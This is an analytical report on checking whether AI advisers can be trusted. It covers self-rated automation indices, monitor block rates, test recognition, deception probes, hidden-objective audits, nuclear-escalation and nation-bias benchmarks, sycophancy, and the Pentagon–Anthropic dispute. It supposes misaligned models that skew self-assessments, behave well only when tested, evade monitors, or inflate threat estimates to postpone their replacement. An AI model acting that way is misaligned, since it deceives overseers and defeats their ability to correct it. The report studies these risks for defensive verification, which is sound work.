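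One of Anthropic's decisions was whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, which would have triggered stricter requirements. The model's scores had roughly reached the limit below which Anthropic could rule this out, so the company relied mainly on staff's impressions and a survey. None of the 16 participants thought the model could do the whole job with the supporting software available then or soon, though some thought it could if that software were powerful enough. This evidence came from people, so it doesn't have the same circularity, but the survey was small and the employees were judging their own company's product.

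METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this kind of evidence in the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. It also warned that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated, and recommended larger samples, finer answer options and other kinds of evidence. The conclusions in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cover only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so they don't extend to the later Claude Mythos Preview.

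An outsider can catch a miscounted answer only if the company lets it see the answers. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the organisation takes no payment for its reviews, though companies provide access and free use of their models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) credits Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with giving METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier reviews. That is progress, but an outsider who corrects a survey has not checked the code that Opus 4.6 debugged.

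A developer could use Wheeler's method almost unchanged for that code, because evaluation software is ordinary software. Engineers could save the model's answers to a test and score them with both the usual program and one that somebody wrote without the model's help. The second program could be slow and ugly. The scores should match exactly, and a person could investigate every difference. Comparing the scores would expose a corrupted scorer, but not a model that had given misleading answers.

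### An automation index with Claude as the judge

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from level 0, where AI isn't involved, to level 5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 per cent of its work at level 4 in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, and more than 90 per cent at level 3 or above. It found no area where Claude was fully autonomous.

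Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make these ratings. Distinguishing level 3 from level 4 requires judging how much the human contributed. A Claude model might give Claude too much credit without meaning to mislead. A misaligned one might prefer a low figure, to avoid alarming anyone about how little people still do, or a high one, to make itself look indispensable. A steady bias would distort the level of the index more than its trend. But if Anthropic replaced the judging model with a newer one, part of any change in the index might come from the new judge.

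People could check the ratings by grading a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's grades. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators who could do this. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that they would come from several organisations and have access comparable to employees'. Globaia (2026), a secondary source, reports that METR studied AI's effect on the pace of Anthropic's work from August to October, using internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. Such a study could show, without using Claude's grades, whether research is speeding up as the index suggests.

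Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and that an online monitor screened every action before it took place. Out of more than a billion decisions, the monitor blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. The monitoring system also flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passes roughly 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people.

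The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong. To find out which, someone needs an independent way to know the right answer, such as planting bad actions and counting how many get through. METR ran a similar exercise in March 2026, when it red-teamed Anthropic's internal monitoring. The 50 transcripts that reach people are also a selected sample. If an AI selects them, reviewers should also read some transcripts drawn at random, including unflagged ones.

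### Does a second AI meet Wheeler's condition?

A faction might ask a second AI to check the first. By Wheeler's standard, the second must not share whatever makes the first misleading on the question at hand, though it doesn't have to be honest about everything. Using another copy of the same model would be like compiling a suspect compiler with itself. An earlier version from the same company is closer to the GNU Mes test, which used different versions of GCC to check the same program.

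Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the errors of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Sharing a developer or an architecture made errors more alike, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

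Suppose two AIs each answer a yes-or-no question about the rival correctly 90 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right 81 per cent of the time and both are wrong 1 per cent of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong once in 82 cases. If the second AI instead repeats half of the first one's mistakes but is still right 90 per cent of the time overall, both are right 85 per cent of the time and both are wrong 5 per cent of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong once in 18 cases. That is still better than a single AI, which is wrong once in ten, but a faction that assumed independence would expect far fewer errors.

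Accuracy complicates any measure of similarity, because two very good models will agree often just by being right. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for this with a measure of the form:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their errors were independent. In the example it is 0.82, and the observed agreement is 0.90, so κ = 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. Independent errors would give a κ of 0. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model assigns to its answers.

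Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. An earlier study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that some models rated their own summaries above others that human readers considered equally good. The better a model was at recognising its own writing, the more it favoured that writing. These results are a reason to doubt a Claude model's judgment of Claude, and a reason not to assume that a rival company's model will be neutral.

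The studies mostly measure unintentional errors, but a faction also has to worry about deliberate deception. Wheeler could treat a shared attack as extremely unlikely because somebody has to write Thompson's code on purpose, whereas a misaligned aim can arise without anyone writing it. Two companies that train their models in similar ways might produce the same unwanted tendency without knowing it. Unlike Britain's double agents, the two models would not need a common controller to deceive in the same way.

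The faction also has no file to compare bit for bit. Two honest AIs can read the same intercepts and reach different estimates of the rival's intentions, so a mismatch may only mean that the question is difficult. A match between compilers leaves the faction with readable source code to inspect, but a match between two AIs doesn't, because nobody can determine a model's goals by reading its billions of numerical weights.

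A simple, well-understood checker was an advantage for Wheeler, but here it has drawbacks as well as benefits. A small or old model may be less likely to share a new model's defects, and its makers may have better reason to trust it. But if it can't follow the analysis it is checking, its approval means little, which is why the monitors in *AI 2027* end up useless. A faction can reduce this problem by giving the weaker model narrower questions. Even if it can't judge a whole threat assessment, it can check whether a translated sentence has the same meaning as the original or whether a cited photograph exists.

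A second AI is probably most useful for finding disagreements. In the example, the two AIs would disagree in 18 per cent of cases if their errors were independent and in 10 per cent if their errors were correlated. People with limited time could check those cases and a random sample of the rest. The faction should choose the second AI itself, from a different developer if possible, and give it the raw material instead of the first AI's summary.

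### When the model recognises the test

A faction can also ignore what an AI says about itself and watch what it does. Testers might give a model a chance to lie for some gain, falsify a result or exceed its permissions, and record whether it does. This doesn't rely on the AI to verify itself, but it still assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in real use.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score is the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The study shows that a model can spot many tests when asked,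 but not that it does so unprompted or changes its behaviour as a result.

Anthropic counted how often Claude Opus 4.6 said during a test that it seemed to be in one. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes Anthropic's finding that this measure had improved since Opus 4.5. But other analysis, inside and outside Anthropic, suggested that the model could often tell a test from real use without saying so. The measure relies on the model to report its own suspicions, so a falling figure could mean fewer suspicions or fewer reports. *System Card Part 2* agrees with Anthropic that this has not distorted the results much so far, but predicts that later models will recognise tests more often and mention it less.

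Passing a test is weaker evidence of trustworthiness if a misaligned AI can recognise the test. Suppose again that the faction's trust estimate is 0.70, and that an honest AI passes 95 per cent of the time. A misaligned AI always passes when it recognises the test, but only half the time when it mistakes the test for real use. If a misaligned AI never recognises the test, a pass raises the trust estimate to 0.82. If it recognises the test 80 per cent of the time, it passes 90 per cent of the time overall, and a pass raises the estimate only to 0.71.

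Running more tests of the same kind helps less than one might expect, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the others. A failure is still evidence of misalignment. In the example, an honest AI fails 5 per cent of the time and a misaligned one that usually recognises the test fails 10 per cent of the time, so a single failure should lower trust in the AI from 0.70 to 0.54. Testers can get better evidence by building tests from real work or by examining records of real work afterwards, though with records they have to establish independently what the AI should have done.

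### Reading what happens inside the model

Researchers can record a language model's internal activity, which gives them a source of evidence they lack for human agents. This activity consists of long lists of numbers that the model computes between reading a text and writing an answer. A *probe* is a simple program that learns to recognise patterns in these numbers, such as one that tends to accompany false statements. It doesn't need the model's cooperation or its account of itself.

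Anthropic's natural language autoencoders use two language models to try to describe a model's internal activity in words. The first turns a numerical record of the activity into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both for a close reconstruction, so the description has to carry real information about the activity. This is a better check than asking the model to describe its own reasoning, because a description unrelated to the activity would produce a poor reconstruction.

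But a good reconstruction doesn't prove that every sentence in the description is true. The second model may rely on a few of the words and ignore an invented detail. The two models might also come to use a phrase to mean something different from what a human reader would understand. And since both are language models, they may share blind spots with the model under study, particularly if they began as copies of it. Researchers can test a description by changing the internal activity it refers to and checking whether the studied model's behaviour changes as the description implies.

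Any such tool needs calibration on cases with known answers. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have those cases. To test a detector of strategic deception, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A false statement isn't enough to show deception, because the model may be mistaken, repeating something from its training or playing a part. The label depends on what the model believed and was trying to achieve, which is what the detector is supposed to reveal. Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds and judge them valuable but insufficient on their own.

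Researchers can easily tell a model to lie and record its activity, but lying on instruction may produce different internal activity from lying for the model's own aims. Suppose that a detector gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of honest answers and catches 95 per cent of the lies that researchers have told the model to tell. The faction uses it on a question that an honest AI would answer truthfully and a misaligned AI would lie about. If the detector works equally well here, a clean reading should raise the trust estimate from 0.70 to 0.98. If it catches only 30 per cent of lies that serve the model's own aims, the estimate should rise only to 0.77. The detector's published results would be the same in both cases, because they cover only lies told on instruction.

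Researchers can get closer to a realistic case by giving a model a hidden aim and testing whether others can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known faults in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then looked for the aim without being told what it was. Three found it, using readings of the model's internals, its behaviour and its training data. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

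That result supports giving investigators full access and is some evidence that hidden aims leave traces people can find. But the researchers had planted the aim, so they knew there was something to find, and the training data contained clues to it. An aim that arose by accident might leave fewer clues. A faction that obtained a model from a supplier might have only the access that the fourth team had.

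Internal readings are still worth collecting because their errors may differ from those of behavioural tests. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test might show that recognition in its internal activity. If the probe, the behavioural test and a human check of the finished work all suggested that the AI was trustworthy, the faction would have better grounds for trust than any number of AI judges could provide. This assumes that the suspect AI had not built the probe, chosen the tests or sorted the work for review.

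## Experiments on how language models judge an adversary and how people use their advice

An AI can give a faction a false picture of its rival without having a hidden aim. Its training texts may lead it to judge one country more harshly than another, or it may tell a frightened official what he already fears. Researchers have tested language models in many simulated crises, but most of these experiments measure what a model would do about an opponent rather than how hostile it thinks the opponent is.

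A model can be good at judging an opponent and bad at recommending what to do, or the reverse. It might judge the opponent accurately and still advise striking first, or exaggerate the opponent's hostility and advise concessions. Leaders who see a reckless recommendation can reject it and keep the analysis behind it. An inflated threat estimate is harder to reject because it looks like a fact about the rival, and leaders base their own plans on it.

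### How readily do models recommend force?

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run invented countries in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use. Even in neutral scenarios, only GPT-4 did much to de-escalate. Rivera and colleagues suggested that the models had learned from scholarship on international relations, which mostly analyses how countries escalate, but did not test this. The study also collected the models' stated reasons, some of which appealed to deterrence or striking first, but it scored only how far their actions escalated, so a model with a high score may have overrated its neighbours' hostility or just been quick to attack. The models are also now several generations old.

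The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI tested models as advisers instead. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios and varied the countries in them to produce 66,473 questions for seven models. When the only choice was whether to use force, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended it to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. The pattern mostly held in the scenarios that all five countries shared.

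The scenarios describe the danger, which leaves the model little to estimate. In one, a country has declared a border treaty void and is considering occupying the disputed land, and its analysts expect to at least equal the neighbour's forces there. The model's answer therefore mostly reflects how willing it is to recommend force to that country, and doesn't show that models exaggerate the threats facing America.

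In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues put 151 scenarios to eight newer models, running each version five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons least often when advising the United States (10 per cent) and most often when advising North Korea (31 per cent). In the 2025 benchmark, by contrast, the United States received some of the most forceful advice. The two benchmarks used different models and options, and both results may be right, but a faction couldn't have predicted the later result from the earlier one. Some of the variation may be sensible, since models cited countries' own policies, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues decline to call the differences bias.

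Some versions of the nuclear scenarios added two sentences, one saying that the situation endangered the country's survival and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. With both sentences added, three of the eight models made nuclear choices significantly more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points, while the other five hardly changed. This is a crude test of how a higher threat estimate affects advice, because the two sentences always appeared together.

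The advice also changed from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who wanted support for a hard line could keep asking until he got it, and might not notice that he had chosen the answer himself.

Changing the language of the question can have a large effect on a model's decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, ran the same scenarios in several languages. In an evenly balanced scenario, Claude Haiku launched a nuclear strike in 33 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese runs. In a desperate scenario, Claude Opus launched in 90 per cent of the English runs and 43 per cent of the Japanese ones. Some other models launched at high rates in every language. Framing also matters. *An analysis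 of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that models took more risks in military scenarios when they faced losses. The faction might have good reason to gamble if it is losing, but translating the question into Japanese adds no information about the rival.

### Do models overstate the rival's hostility?

The clearest evidence that escalation and misjudgment are separate comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had three models play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Payne scored the moves on a scale that the models never saw, with tactical nuclear use at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000. This let him compare each forecast with the opponent's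 actual move.

| Model | Average size of forecast error | Average direction of error | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 6 too hostile | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 43 too mild | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 55 too hostile | 79% |

Claude judged its opponents most accurately, with almost no bias toward overrating or underrating them, yet it used tactical nuclear weapons in more games than the other two models. If overrating the opponent were the main cause of escalation, Gemini should have used them in more games than Claude. A faction that tested an adviser like Claude only on its forecasts would have found few problems.

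The direction of each model's error is weaker evidence, because the models faced different opponents. GPT-5.2 had to forecast Claude, which often went further than it had announced, while Gemini had to forecast GPT-5.2, which was usually restrained. A few surprises can also dominate an average, because the scale scores a major conventional operation at 80 and a strategic nuclear threat at 850.

GPT-5.2's restraint disappeared in games with a deadline. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900. Its share of wins rose from zero to 75 per cent, partly because its opponents had learned to expect restraint. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but forecast only another threat. On that turn, one of the game's random accidents made GPT-5.2's move more extreme, and all-out nuclear war followed. An official shown only the forecast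 would have missed the danger described in Gemini's assessment.

ChatGPT seemed too mild when it played Russia in a November 2025 wargame at George Mason University's National Security Institute. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the game, in which ChatGPT faced fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from NATO countries. The crisis began with a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. When Norway tried to inspect it, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard vessels, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the boarding. Reviewers recognised this mixture of pressure and deniability, but experts on Russia found the AI too logical and measured. It never made a direct nuclear threat, and it never switched suddenly from restraint to disproportionate force the way they thought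 Moscow sometimes does.

Anyone who used this simulated Russia to predict the real one might therefore underestimate the risk of sudden escalation. The result is partly due to the instructions, which penalised escalation and gave ChatGPT no account of Vladimir Putin's temperament. The attachés and four outside experts judged how plausible the AI's Russia seemed, which couldn't establish how the real Russia would have behaved.

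Experiments that keep an act the same and change only the country come closer to isolating bias in a threat estimate. For *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios in which one country violates international law against another, then swapped the two names. They asked seven models to classify the act, rate its severity and argue each side's case. An AI judge scored each pair of answers for uneven treatment, from 0 (none) to 15. Every model treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than invented countries or pairs without a recent quarrel, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. The judge's own bias is unlikely to have produced the gap, because a second AI judge and judges who couldn't see the countries' names gave similar results.

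However, rewording only the opening sentence also made the answers substantially inconsistent, so much of the unevenness was unrelated to the countries. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points to that inconsistency. Some models refused the task, or rejected the scenario as false, for only one of the two countries. A faction might not recognise this as bias. If its AI readily analysed accusations against the rival but refused to analyse the same accusations against an ally, the reports together would make the rival look worse even if each one was fair.

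*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) tested four models on material from the United Nations Security Council. The models' answers leaned against China and Russia and towards the United States, Britain and France, and they disproportionately named Russia as the country behind hypothetical vetoes. The unbiased baselines matter because a country that uses its veto more often should be named more often. If the lean carries over to intelligence analysis, an American faction would have its fears of Moscow confirmed a little too easily, while a Russian faction using the same model might be told that Washington was more benign than it is.

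Simply telling a model to be fair may not correct this. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) found that models favoured particular countries' versions of historical events, and that telling them to avoid bias had a limited effect.

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) found that Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, rarely attributed hostile motives to a whistleblower unless it was told he had a grudge. When people described in their own words why an employee had acted as he did after learning of his colleagues' misconduct, between 8.5 and 16.3 per cent of answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues. Only 0 to 1 per cent of Gemma's answers did. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma named a hostile motive in 55 to 93 per cent of its answers. A sentence of similar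 length about moving an armchair had little effect.

A whistleblower is much more sympathetic than a hostile government, so the charity may not extend to a rival. The effect of the grudge is more likely to carry over, because intelligence files contain many reasons for resentment. If it does, whoever decides which old grievances go into the file could influence the threat estimate more than the model's general tendencies do.

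### Agreeing with a frightened user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with what its user believes, or seems to believe, at the expense of the truth. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) cite tests of seven model families in which a user's stated opinion led the models to agree with a wrong answer 63.7 per cent of the time on average. Such a model is likely to agree with an official who says he expects an attack.

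Batista and Griffiths show that an agreeable assistant can mislead a perfectly rational user without saying anything false. When a user who holds a hypothesis *h\** asks for evidence, an unbiased assistant draws an example *d* from the world as it is, with probability p(d | truth). An agreeable one draws it from the world as it would be if the user were right, with probability p(d | h\*). The user doesn't know this, so he applies Bayes' rule as if the example were unbiased. His reasoning is circular because his own hypothesis determined which evidence he saw. If many people begin with different hypotheses, in proportion to how well the first evidence supports each, they each become more confident in their starting hypothesis, but their beliefs are on average no closer to the truth.

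Suppose an official in the faction puts the probability of an attack by the rival at 0.20 and asks the AI for signs that one is coming. Each item in the file has a 60 per cent chance of looking menacing if the rival is preparing to attack and a 40 per cent chance if it isn't. The AI returns five menacing items, all of them true. If the AI had picked them at random, the official's estimate should rise to 0.65. But a large file would contain five such items whatever the rival intended, so his estimate should stay at about 0.20. A colleague who asked the same AI for signs of restraint would be reassured, and both could cite accurate reports.

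Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, who tried to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 with help from a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but it is natural to guess something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two. Among people who used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with its normal behaviour, 5.9 per cent found the rule. When the chatbot showed random sequences that obeyed the rule, 29.5 per cent did. People who used the ordinary version also became more confident, about as much as those whose chatbot was told to flatter them.

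Having the AI argue against an official's view may help less than showing the official randomly chosen evidence. When the chatbot deliberately chose sequences that contradicted the person's guess, 14.1 per cent of participants found the rule. That was better than with the ordinary chatbot, but only about half the rate with random sequences. A number puzzle is very different from an intelligence file, but the result suggests that officials should read some raw reports drawn at random, as well as asking the AI for the opposing case.

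Officials can't avoid the problem just by keeping their opinions to themselves. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) found that models' analysis moved towards a user's stated goals even when the user expressed no belief and the evidence stayed the same. An official who mentioned that he was drafting a request for more missile defences might therefore get a more alarming assessment than an official looking for savings would. He might also prefer that assessment, since other experiments that Batista and Griffiths describe found that people rated agreeable answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again.

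A sycophantic AI and one that secretly wants to raise alarm could give a frightened official the same report. The faction can start to tell them apart by having someone ask the same question as if he thought the danger was exaggerated. A sycophantic AI should then lower its estimate, but one that benefits from alarm has no reason to unless it suspects a test.

### Would officials correct the model?

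In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a security-related identification task, with advice from a human or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly too reluctant to use its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, a tendency that levelled off among those who knew the most. Intelligence analysts might do better than these members of the public, but a short training course could leave officials with the level of knowledge at which over-reliance was greatest. Experience with a particular adviser helps people only if they learn when it was wrong, as Jones and colleagues found with their consistently mistaken assistant.

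In the Arctic wargame, where specialists faced ChatGPT, the AI declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform and cited a 1974 convention on safety at sea. The Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for such zones, but Wolfe reports that the allies still had to debate how to answer the invented legal claim. ChatGPT also offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas, which Russia doesn't export to Poland. The allies were treating the AI as an opponent, so they had good reason to look for mistakes, which officials might not do with their own adviser. A mistaken judgment of Moscow's intentions would also have been much harder to catch, because they couldn't have checked it against a published text.

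An AI may also be able to talk officials out of their doubts. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The scenario in *AI 2027* requires Agent-5 to be only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, which now seems a modest assumption. But giving money to charity is a much smaller step than giving an AI control of weapons, and a general has staff officers, rival agencies and time to reconsider.

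### An experiment in which alarm pays

No model in these studies stood to gain from giving a higher threat estimate. Payne's simulation comes closest to such a case, because the models were trying to win and readily deceived each other. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but in the middle of the scale it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. That resembles the informant in Sobel's model, who is truthful while little is at stake. But Claude was bluffing an opponent in a game that allowed it, whereas its forecasts were for its own use, so it had good reason to make them accurate.

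To test the faction's worry, researchers could write several hundred intelligence files about an invented rival and decide in advance which ones describe preparations for an attack. The model would read each file and estimate the probability of an attack for a commander. In one version, a memo in the file would state that an estimate above 50 per cent will lead the commander to postpone the AI's replacement and give it wider access. In a second version, the same estimate would bring the replacement forward. In a third, the estimate would not affect the AI. A model that adjusts its estimates to stay in service should give higher ones in the first version than in the second, while a merely alarmist model should give estimates that are too high in all three.

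*BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring sycophancy, supplies a suitable way to score the difference. It uses the change in log odds:

change = ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁))

If a file led to an estimate of 0.20 without the incentive and 0.30 with it, the change in log-odds would be 0.54. BASIL also compares a model's answer when nobody has expressed an opinion with its answers when a third party or the user has. Researchers should also make this comparison. Otherwise, if the memo hints that the commander expects an attack, they could mistake sycophancy for self-interest.

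The test would have to be large because models often change their answers. If 20 per cent of estimates were above 50 per cent in one version and 30 per cent were in another, researchers would need about 300 files in each version for a four in five chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. They might need fewer if they compared the same files across versions.

They would also have to disguise it well. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war in 32 situations. The average was 20.7 out of 100. When he added one sentence saying they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and every model's own average fell too. Gemini 3.1 Pro's dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. The models also gave less weight to the chance of winning. Chupilkin didn't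 vary how hostile the other country was, so the result doesn't show that a test would change a threat estimate. But a memo that spells out what the AI stands to gain might look a lot like a test, and the model might then behave as it thinks the testers want.

Internal readings could help with that problem. Wu and Shi's study of motives compared Gemma's ratings with a probe's simultaneous readings of its internal activity. The two roughly agreed for malice, so Gemma didn't seem to see more malice than it reported. For duty and concern for others, its ratings were higher than the probe's readings. A similar comparison might reveal a model that reported a danger while internally representing the rival as harmless, but researchers would first need to calibrate the probe on files whose meaning was undisputed.

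If ordinary models passed, the faction still couldn't conclude that a misaligned one would, because the ordinary models might have been able to skew the estimate but lacked an aim that would lead them to. Researchers could train another model to pursue its own continued operation, much as Marks and colleagues planted a hidden aim for their auditing teams to find, and test it on the same files. This would show whether such an aim leads to a skewed estimate, but not how often the aim arises by accident.

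Analysts could then take the commander's place. Some would receive only the model's assessment, and others would also get twenty raw reports drawn at random from the file. Because the researchers would have decided what the rival was planning, they could measure how much of the skew each group removed. This would be harder to measure in real conflicts, because it may never become clear whether a rival that didn't attack had been planning to.

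## American intelligence and military use of language models in 2026

Public sources show that American intelligence agencies and armed forces use language models in their work on foreign adversaries, and kept using them through a war in 2026. These sources rarely reveal what a model wrote about an enemy or whether anyone acted on it.

### What the CIA and the military have disclosed

In a speech on 9 April, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The agency plans for AI "coworkers" to sort material, flag trends and help draft key judgments, the short conclusions that leaders are most likely to read, in the next few years. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

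Ellis said that the AI would not do the analysts' thinking for them. But an analyst who starts from a drafted conclusion has to notice its flaws, which is hard when the draft is fluent and the deadline is close. The AI coworkers will also check drafts against the CIA's standards for good analysis. If the same model wrote and checked a draft, its approval would be little evidence that the draft met those standards.

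Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the AI-generated report as produced without human involvement. Defense One's account of the speech doesn't make that claim, and it doesn't identify the report's subject or readers.

More is known about the military's use of Claude because Anthropic sued the government. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records that defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025, under terms that permit analysis of foreign intelligence.

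Claude was still in use in the conflict with Iran in April 2026, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports the military's assurance that humans make the final decisions. This assurance covers who approves a strike, but not whether a model found the target, ranked it above others or summarised the intelligence about it. A commander could make every final decision and still depend on AI for most of his information.

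### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon trusted Anthropic until early 2026. It had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do in surveillance.

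Pete Hegseth, the department's head, met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The California court later pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security and the second implied it was essential. Shortly before the deadline on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

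Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, that the model might degrade as the company introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or back doors. Two days later he wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft.

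Anthropic refuted Michael's main technical claim in the lawsuits. It showed, and the government did not dispute, that the company cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that an installed model doesn't change by itself. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. It argued instead that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

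Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic. The law in that case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and the judge found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating the model. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge thought this law required malice too. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open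 in November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Distrusting the supplier

The Pentagon mainly feared that Anthropic would deliberately train Claude to refuse work or do it differently, a separate concern from Claude developing aims of its own. In its later filings, the government argued that Anthropic could secretly alter the model before delivery so that its behaviour reflected the company's "moral and policy judgments". Such a model would resemble a controlled source more than a misaligned AI, because Anthropic would be directing what it reported.

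The evidence for this fear was modest. Claude had refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation. RedState reports that press accounts in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use. The appeals court still found it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a battle and that people might die as a result.

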